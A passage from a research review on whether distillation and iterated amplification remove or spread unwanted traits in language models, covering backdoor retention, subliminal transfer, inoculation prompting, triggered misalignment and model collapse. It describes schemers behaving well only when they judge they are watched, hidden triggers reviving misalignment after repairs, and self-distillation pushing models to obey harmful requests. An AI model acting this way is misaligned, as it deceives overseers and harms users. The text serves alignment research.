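The switch was most reliable when a flag in the prompt controlled the behavior. In one example, every prompt gave a value for x and told the model to write like a 7-year-old if x was below 0.9 and like an academic otherwise. After training only on values below 0.9, the model wrote like a 7-year-old whatever the value of x. The same happened when the condition was the year and training used only 2025. The switch was much less common when Xu and colleagues removed the condition and told the model which style to use.

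Variety in the training prompts made the old behavior more durable. When the language tag in training specified English, French or German at random, the model still followed a request for Spanish, because it could not do well in training without using the tag. Superficial variety, such as tags specifying English, British English or Scottish English, was not enough, and the model went back to answering requests for Spanish in some kind of English.

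Xu and colleagues offer linear regression as a partial explanation. In a simplified version, a model's output is

u · task + v · flag

and a penalty on large weights shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If the flag is 0 throughout training, v has no effect on the output, so the data never push back against the penalty. If v shrinks by 0.1% a step, less than 1% of it is left after 5,000 steps, and the model then gives almost the same output whether the flag is 0 or 1. If the flag varies in training, shrinking v causes errors, and the data hold it in place.

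This fits the results with flags and with variety, but it doesn't explain why the model forgets the flag sooner than the many other things it isn't using. The researchers also considered whether ignoring the flag helps the model predict its training data, but that can't be the reason in self-distillation, where the model is already the best predictor of its own answers. They doubt that any short theory covers all their results.

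Small changes in wording could reverse the result. A model trained to answer in English ignored requests for Spanish, but a model trained to answer in Spanish still obeyed requests for English. Training on prompts that asked for a mention of elephants did not stop the model from mentioning cats on request, whereas training on prompts that asked for plants did stop it from mentioning animals. The result also depended on which model was imitated. Smaller models switched less often than larger ones, which surprised the researchers.

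A schemer's case would probably be closer to the varied prompts than to the flags. It would use many clues to judge whether anyone was watching, and it would have to rely on that judgment throughout training to keep behaving well. Xu and colleagues warn that experiments in which a few tokens mark the difference between training and real use may make bad behavior look easier to remove than it is.

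The same process can also remove good behavior, because it favors whichever behavior is easier to keep, which may not be the safer one. Suppose the human in an amplification team always asks before taking an irreversible step, but no question in the distillation data involves such a step. A student that starts from old weights could lose this rule for the same reason the Qwen model lost its flag.

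### Whether the models had simply become worse

In most of these settings, the alternative behavior amounts to ignoring an instruction. A commenter pointed out that a model that had become generally worse at following instructions would produce the same results. The company Thinking Machines had fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own outputs, and the model's score on an instruction-following test fell. Although a model in theory has nothing to learn from its own outputs, random variation in the first few steps changes it a little, and from then on it is training on the outputs of a slightly different model.

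Xu and colleagues at first counted a switch only if the model kept more than 90% of its original score on MMLU. Because MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, it could miss damage to longer reasoning or instruction-following. After the comment, they also required the model to keep more than 90% of its original score on both competition mathematics and a separate test of instruction-following. Self-distillation did less damage than the other methods, so it looked better under the new standard than under the old one. Their other main conclusions stayed the same.

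A general decline is unlikely to explain the cases that passed the stricter test. The test can't exclude a narrow decline, because the researchers were measuring the loss of the ability to follow one particular instruction. They also found that when training at high learning rates did lower a score, as few as ten examples of the relevant task often restored it, so the training had evidently suppressed the skill rather than removed it. The behavior that the model stopped showing may also have been only suppressed.

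### Passing on a skill without a trait

A different approach is to accept that a powerful teacher may have a bad disposition and try to extract only its skills. Greenblatt proposed this for a model suspected of scheming, in an analysis for Redwood Research. Prasanna and colleagues tested a harmless version, with mathematics as the skill and a preference for owls, wolves or elephants as the trait.

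Their teacher was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, prompted to love one of the animals. The student was Llama-3.3-70B, which is larger but worse at math. The data consisted of the teacher's answers, 40% to competition math problems and the rest to ordinary chat requests. The chat requests were necessary because the math answers alone didn't pass on much of the preference. The researchers removed every answer that contained any of about 20 animal-related words or that another model flagged, so the preference could spread only by subliminal transfer.

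After training once on each of 16,000 different examples, the student named the teacher's animal in 34% of its answers and solved 77% of the test problems. The table compares this result with several attempts to weaken the preference, all of which also used 16,000 examples in total, counting repeats.

| Training data | Names the teacher's animal | Math problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 different examples | 34% | 77% |
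| Prompts paraphrased | 22% | 78% |
| Answers paraphrased in pieces | 11% | 73% |
| Answers paraphrased whole | 5% | 53% |
| 1,000 examples, repeated 16 times | 2% | about 77% |

Training the student repeatedly on the same answers removed almost all of the preference without hurting its performance in mathematics. The researchers suspect that a student that sees the same answers many times memorizes their wording instead of picking up the faint pattern they share. Dong and colleagues similarly found that students learn a trait better from more varied data. With eight or 16 repetitions, the student's preference first rose and then fell, so stopping training early could have left more of it.

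Another advantage of a smaller dataset is that it is less likely to include rare misbehavior. If one answer in 10,000 contains visible misbehavior, 16,000 different answers have about an 80% chance of including at least one such answer, while 1,000 answers have a chance of less than 10%. People can also read 1,000 answers much more carefully. The drawback is that a bad answer that gets through is repeated 16 times.

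Paraphrasing involves a trade-off because the student does it. Rewriting the teacher's answers replaces the teacher's word choices, which carry the preference, but also some of the reasoning that makes the answers worth learning from. When the student rewrote whole answers at once, it often made them much shorter. Rewriting only the prompts preserves the reasoning but also more of the preference.

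Prasanna and colleagues also replaced 5, 10 or 20% of the teacher's data with answers the student model had written before training. This reduced the preference, but it also reduced the gain in mathematics, so it was no better than learning less from the teacher.

The last method the researchers tried was inoculation prompting. During training, the student's prompt names the unwanted trait, for instance by telling the student that it loves owls. Because the prompt already accounts for any owl-like pattern in the data, training is less likely to change the student's own preferences. At test time, the researchers replace the prompt with a neutral one. This preserved the gain in mathematics, but it suppressed the preference better when the prompt precisely named the animal than when it said the student loved animals in general. A developer who doesn't know what is wrong with a teacher can't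 write a prompt that names the trait.

A favorite animal is also a weak stand-in for misalignment. The student may have acquired only a tendency to name owls when asked about animals, rather than a preference for them. A goal that shapes how a model plans may be harder to pass on. The weaker transfer of complicated traits between unrelated models suggests this. Such a goal could instead be harder to block, and Prasanna and colleagues don't know whether repetition would work against it.

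### Repairs that hide the problem

Prasanna and colleagues tested their inoculated students only with a neutral prompt. *Conditional misalignment* also tests prompts that resemble the training prompt. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data containing 90 questions whose answers matched details of Hitler's life, such as a fondness for Wagner. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when a question used the same formatting as those 90. They then trained ten models with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In nine of the ten, this nearly eliminated the behavior when the instruction was absent from the test prompt, but those nine called themselves Hitler almost every time when it was present.

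Other instructions had a similar effect, even some that said the opposite. Telling the models never to adopt an unexpected character also brought Hitler back at substantial rates. The models had apparently tied the behavior to the general form of the instruction rather than its meaning. With a different inoculation prompt, the behavior returned only for very similar wording. Xu and colleagues also found that wording mattered when they used inoculation against reward hacking. An ordinary instruction to cheat during training reduced cheating later, but the benefit disappeared when they expressed the instruction as a flag. Rewording the test prompt restored the benefit.

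Training on a model's own answers reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. In one experiment, *Conditional misalignment* trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for them. Under the same prompt, the trained model later gave misaligned answers to 22% of general questions when the wrong answers had come from Qwen3-32B, and to 12% when they had come from GPT-4.1 itself. With GPT-4.1's own answers, the effect also no longer spread to similar prompts. Amplification is somewhere between the two cases, because copies of the current model produce much of the team's work but the human directs it.

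Diluting bad data can hide misalignment too. The researchers trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which every fish dish, a fifth of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. When a prompt said that someone was bored on a fishing trip, rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers had a stronger effect. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of general questions, but to 22% when a system prompt asked it to format its answer as a Python string. For GPT-4.1, the rate with that prompt was 31%.

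The closest parallel to distilling away a known fault is repairing a model that is already misaligned. The researchers first trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, which made it broadly misaligned. They then trained it on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless answers written by GPT-4.1, which is sequence distillation from a well-behaved teacher. After 10,000 answers, its misalignment rate on the ordinary tests was close to zero, with no meaningful loss of truthfulness. When the prompts requested a Python string, the rate was 0.41%, or about ten answers out of 2,400, concentrated on two of the eight test questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these prompts.

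So the repair removed most of the misalignment, even on prompts containing the cue, and the rest was rare and tied to a trigger. A developer who tested only general questions would have had little reason to look for it. The researchers got similar results with a public instruction dataset for the repair, and with the DeepSeek-V3.1 model. In all these experiments, the repaired model kept its old weights. Based on Lee and colleagues' results, distilling it into a fresh network should remove more of the misalignment, provided that the teacher doesn't show it on the distillation prompts. At a rate of 0.41%, though, the teacher would have about a 98% chance of giving at least one misaligned answer to 1,000 prompts containing the cue.

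## What happens over several rounds

A small leftover fault matters more in iterated amplification than in a single repair, because the next team calls the new model many times. Amplification multiplies whatever misbehavior distillation leaves, so misbehavior can grow from round to round even if distillation removes most of it each time.

### The threshold for growth

A team that makes k calls, any of which can spoil the answer, fails at a rate of about kε when ε is small. If the student keeps a share r of these failures, the next model's failure rate is

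ε′ ≈ r · k · ε

Misbehavior dies out over the rounds if rk is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Epidemiologists use the same threshold for infections, which fade if each case causes fewer than one new case on average.

The table shows two hypothetical chains with ten calls per answer. The retention rates, 3% and 85%, are roughly those of two students in Mansurov and colleagues' backdoor experiments, the first trained on sampled text and the second by logit distillation.

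| Rounds completed | Failure rate at r = 3% | Failure rate at r = 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.85% |
| 2 | 0.009% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 0.003% | 44% |
| 4 | 0.0008% | 85% |

These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic. They assume that r stays constant, calls fail independently and the team doesn't vote. The retention rates were also measured on a backdoor, and if its trigger reaches all ten copies, the team fails no more often than one copy would. The failure rate is then multiplied by r each round instead of rk, so even at r = 85%, only about a fifth of the original rate is left after ten rounds.

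Random slips are closer to independent, but their r is close to 1, so a low failure rate grows almost tenfold per round. Mansurov and colleagues found low retention for sampled text, but that helps only with misbehavior that the samples don't contain.

Larger teams lower the threshold for r, which is 1/k. With 100 calls per answer, even a retention rate of 3% triples the failure rate each round. Below the threshold, failures still don't disappear completely if distillation adds new ones at a rate δ. They settle at

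ε = δ / (1 − rk)

If δ is 0.01%, this is 0.014% when rk is 0.3. It rises to 0.1% when rk is 0.9, because each new fault then persists for many rounds.

### New questions in every round

In practice r would change, because developers give the team new questions in every round. Suppose a model has a backdoor that responds to questions about taxes. The early rounds cover only construction costs, so the trigger is missing from the distillation data and little of the backdoor passes on. Later the team is asked how a city could pay for its transit system, and questions about taxes enter the data. The student's training examples then include the misbehavior, and the student learns it along with the rest of the team's answers. If such questions have a 10% chance of entering the data in any one round, the chance that they enter within ten rounds is 65%.

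The damage depends on how much of the backdoor is left when the trigger first appears in the distillation prompts. Suppose 150 prompts contain the trigger, as in *Inherited or Learned?*, and all copies in a team respond to it together. If the trigger appears in the first round, all 150 answers are bad. If it appears after three rounds at r = 85%, the team still misbehaves on 61% of these prompts, which gives about 92 bad answers. After three rounds at r = 3%, all 150 answers are almost certainly good, and they train the student against the backdoor. Low retention in the early rounds can therefore protect the later ones, as long as the trigger doesn't appear too soon.

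In experiments by Dong and colleagues, subliminal transfer also grew with the size of the dataset, so developers who collect more data in later rounds may raise r without noticing. Because the factors multiply, one bad round can undo several good ones. With ten independent calls, two rounds at r = 3% cut the failure rate to 9% of its starting value, and a third at 95% brings it back up to 86%.

### An experiment with a failing overseer

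In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, Richard Möhn proposed measuring these effects with real amplification. He wanted to find out when amplification raises or lowers the failure rate, and whether developers always need a separate step, such as voting, to lower it. He planned to take the code from Christiano and colleagues' 2018 experiments, make the overseer fail on purpose, and then repeat the test in a version that used reinforcement learning. Christiano funded the project.

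Möhn only ran experiments with a tiny model on easy tasks. He was encouraged that the model learned to be more reliable than the team it was imitating. He said the other results either confirmed what he already understood about the code or were useless because of mistakes. When he left AI alignment research in 2020, the version with reinforcement learning was still a plan.

The encouraging result means r was below 1. This is plausible for tasks with a single right answer, where a student can avoid copying its teacher's scattered errors. But the result doesn't show that rk was below 1. A student that makes half as many errors as a team of ten calls still fails about five times as often as the model used for those calls.

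### How rare outputs vanish

Most research on repeated imitation leaves out amplification, so k is 1. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that models trained on each other's text lose their rare outputs first. They called this model collapse.

In the simplest case, the learner is perfect, so each model reproduces the exact frequencies in its data and then writes M samples to train the next model. An output with frequency q is missing from those samples with probability (1 − q)^M, and once missing, it never returns. In other rounds it is sampled more often than its frequency predicts, so its average frequency over many chains stays at q. Every chain eventually produces only one output. Since the average stays at q, a given output must be the one that remains in a share q of the chains. A fault that starts in 0.1%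 of answers would therefore disappear from 99.9% of chains and appear in every answer in the remaining 0.1%.

Complete takeover requires an enormous number of rounds, but rare faults start disappearing early. If a fault is so rare that a large dataset contains one case of it on average, random sampling gives it a 37% chance of being absent from the first dataset and an 84% chance of being gone by the tenth. Most chains of rounds therefore become cleaner, but the few that keep the fault have about six cases each, because the average across all chains is still one.

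Chance also matters near the threshold for growth. If each bad answer leads to an average of 1.2 bad answers in the next dataset, a fault that starts with a single case still has a 69% probability of dying out. If the average is 8.5, as in the chain with r = 85%, the probability is 0.02%.

Real models also add their own errors. Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, then trained its successors on generated text. Later models wrote more of what the original model considered likely, but they also wrote some text that the original would never have produced. The researchers generated the training text by searching for likely continuations, which itself favors common outputs, so random sampling may not explain the whole shift toward likely text. When they mixed a random 10% of the original data into each round, performance declined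 only slightly.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that many people have misunderstood this research. They found eight different definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. The most alarming predictions assume that developers delete all earlier data after each round. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this unrealistic, but they take the loss of rare outputs seriously. However, *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result in which collapse persists even when developers mix real and generated data.

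If developers keep old data, a bad answer from an early team stays in the training data of every later student, so rare misbehavior could return after it had died out. Deleting the old data avoids this, but later students may also lose rare good behavior, such as caution in an unusual emergency.

Schaeffer and colleagues also describe an example that resembles the drift away from the human that lucarade predicted. They fit a bell curve to n numbers, draw n new numbers from it, fit another curve to those, and repeat. Over many rounds the curve gets narrower and its center wanders. After t rounds, the center's typical distance from its starting point is √(t/n) times the original standard deviation. With 1,000 numbers, that is a tenth of a standard deviation after ten rounds, so sampling alone causes very slow drift. A network that makes systematic errors in learning could drift much faster.

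Counting rare outputs may not reveal such changes. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators for six rounds on a mixture of real pictures and altered output from the previous generator. At the end, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the share of typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level. The alterations had scattered the typical bags and caused the classifier to label other items as bags. Similarly, a monitor could report a steady rate of misbehavior while one kind replaces another.

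### Cutting off unlikely outputs

Developers can speed up the loss of rare outputs by not sampling them. A student project at Stanford in 2026 tried this on a misaligned model. The students trained a small add-on to Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice, which made the model misaligned on other subjects too. Then, in each of ten rounds, the model answered 1,024 prompts and trained on its own answers. The students sampled each token only from the model's 20 most likely, and only from those that together made up the top 80% of the probability.

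After ten rounds, the share of misaligned answers had fallen from 17.5% to 13.5%, and the answers had become more coherent. For this test, the students had strengthened the add-on's effect fivefold to make the misalignment easier to see.

The students attribute the reduction to the cutoff. Tokens outside the permitted set never appear in the training answers, so each round of training makes them less likely. Misaligned tokens rare enough to fall outside the set gradually disappear, but if they are common enough to fall inside it, the model trains on them and misalignment can grow. A second experiment fits this account. The students built the fault into the model's weights at normal and at fivefold strength, then ran ten rounds on each version with a new add-on. Misalignment fell from 10.2% to 5.8% in the normal-strength version but rose from 15.2% to 19.0% in the fivefold version.

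To look for the mechanism, the students asked the models to choose dinner guests from history. At normal strength, the first names and surnames of dictators had a combined probability of 0.23% as the next token, compared with 35.5% for a list of figures such as Einstein and Curie. At fivefold strength, the dictators' probability rose to 1.58% while the other list's fell to 12.2%, and "Hitler" was more likely than "Newton". Even at normal strength, though, dictators' names appeared in 0.51% of 50,000 samples, so the cutoff may not have removed them as thoroughly as the explanation requires.

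The main result is also statistically weak. Each test used 400 answers, and misaligned answers fell from 70 (17.5%) to 54 (13.5%). Sampling noise alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in eight, even if all answers were independent. The experiment used one model, one kind of harmful data and one AI judge, and ran each condition once. Still, the explanation is consistent with the effects of voting and low temperatures, which also remove misbehavior that is unlikely in a given situation and entrench misbehavior that is likely there.

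### Ten generations from the same base

A trait that shifts many common words slightly is harder to cut off. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that research on subliminal learning had covered only a single distillation step, and suggests investigating whether traits persist over several. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed one trait through ten steps. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and had it continue 30,000 lists of numbers. They filtered out every answer that contained words and trained a new copy of the original model on the rest. That copy then generated the training data for the next, and so on.

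The first model mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. Across three such chains, the rate fell to 55.6% after one distillation step and 21.1% after ten. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The average retention rate per step rose from 55.6% in the first step to 86% between the first and fifth generations and 93% between the fifth and tenth. If it had stayed at 55.6%, only 0.3% of the trait would have been left after ten steps. Part of the rise may come from the change of data, since the first model learned from text about owls and the later ones from numbers. Still, developers who extrapolated from r in the first round would have badly underestimated how long the trait would last.

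Vo and colleagues also compared the students' activations with the original model's, measuring how far each student had shifted in the direction that training on owls had moved the teachers in the other chains. After ten generations, this shift was still about 58% of the teacher's. Without Qwen's standard opening instructions, the last students didn't mention owls in any of 180 answers, but their activations were still shifted on all 20 test prompts. Adding the students' shift to the original model's activations made it mention owls in 19% of answers, again without the opening instructions. A behavioral test can therefore miss a trait that a chain of models still carries, though nobody has tested whether a model that never shows the trait would pass it on.

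These chains don't show how a typical trait would fare. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three chains because the filter kept most of their teachers' lists. Among eight teachers trained in the same way, the share the filter kept ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, so some students would have had very little to learn from. A love of owls is also harmless, and training changed only a small add-on to each student, the setting where subliminal transfer works best.

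If every student starts from the same base model, each round meets the main condition of Cloud and colleagues' theorem. Using a newly initialized network in each round would remove that condition, but it would not prevent transfer through ordinary text. It could also make ten rounds cost as much as ten pretraining runs.

### Traits that persist openly

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), Roe, Sanderson and colleagues studied traits that were visible in the training data. They gave models one of seven traits, including misalignment, sycophancy and superstitious optimism, and trained each new model on its predecessor's answers or documents. As in the owl experiment, they started each round from the original model. Most traits faded or stayed about the same. With enough training examples, one trait, a mystical and effusive tone, persisted for at least 20 rounds.

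A trait grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 trials with documents, and this growth was hard to reproduce. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples, but almost vanished when it had learned from 26. In repeat trials that started from the same first model with new random seeds, superstitious optimism grew in none of ten attempts and sycophancy grew in five of ten. Models in which a trait grew usually wrote worse, and one ended up answering with strings of lucky emojis.

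Roe and colleagues conclude that, at worst, each new generation reliably shows a trait about as much as the last. But a single model wrote their data, so k was 1. In iterated amplification, a retention rate near 1 would be enough for rapid growth if the lapses in different calls were independent and the team failed to catch them. A rate that keeps a trait stable in their experiments could be well above the threshold for growth when a team makes ten calls.

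### When the weights carry over

Traits grew much more reliably when Roe and colleagues kept the weights from round to round and switched to direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to make one more likely and the other less likely. The preferred answer came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original. Each round therefore pushed the model further from the original, and some traits grew to an extreme. The growth mostly disappeared when the researchers restarted from the original model each time. Their online summary, *iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent*, reports that keeping the weights while training by plain imitation did not reproduce the growth. Imitation gives the student a target to match, whereas these preference pairs kept pushing it in one direction. Developers could create a similar push in iterated amplification if they rewarded each student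 for preferring the team's answers to those of an earlier model.

According to the summary, restarting is also unrealistic for companies, because it prevents them from making cumulative improvements to a model. This is less of a problem for iterated amplification, where the team's answers carry the improvements forward, though the student has to relearn them from those answers in every round.

Imitation can also increase misaligned behavior when the student keeps the previous round's weights. In the main experiments of *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, the teacher was the current model with a short cue in its prompt, and the student was the same model without the cue. This is a little like amplification with a single copy, since amplification also gives copies of the current model extra context. The training used 20 harmful requests, all of which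 the models at first refused or answered safely. After training with the cue "Excellent", Qwen3-14B obeyed 97% of 440 other harmful requests, up from 31%, and Phi-4 obeyed 94%, up from 26%. The cue "I like Owls" also strongly increased compliance, but "Do not help with my request" did not. Replacing the cue with feedback from a simulated user who accepted and praised refusals still raised Qwen's rate to as much as 64%.

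The retention rate can't explain this, because the teacher's first training answers contained no misbehavior to retain. Training produced the fault or brought it out, and each updated model then taught the next. The models already had faults before training, since they obeyed more than a quarter of the test requests. The figures are peaks, because the researchers reported the stage of training with the highest scores for harmful behavior. Random harmless prompts did not cause misalignment in their preliminary tests, but mixing such prompts with the harmful ones did not prevent it.
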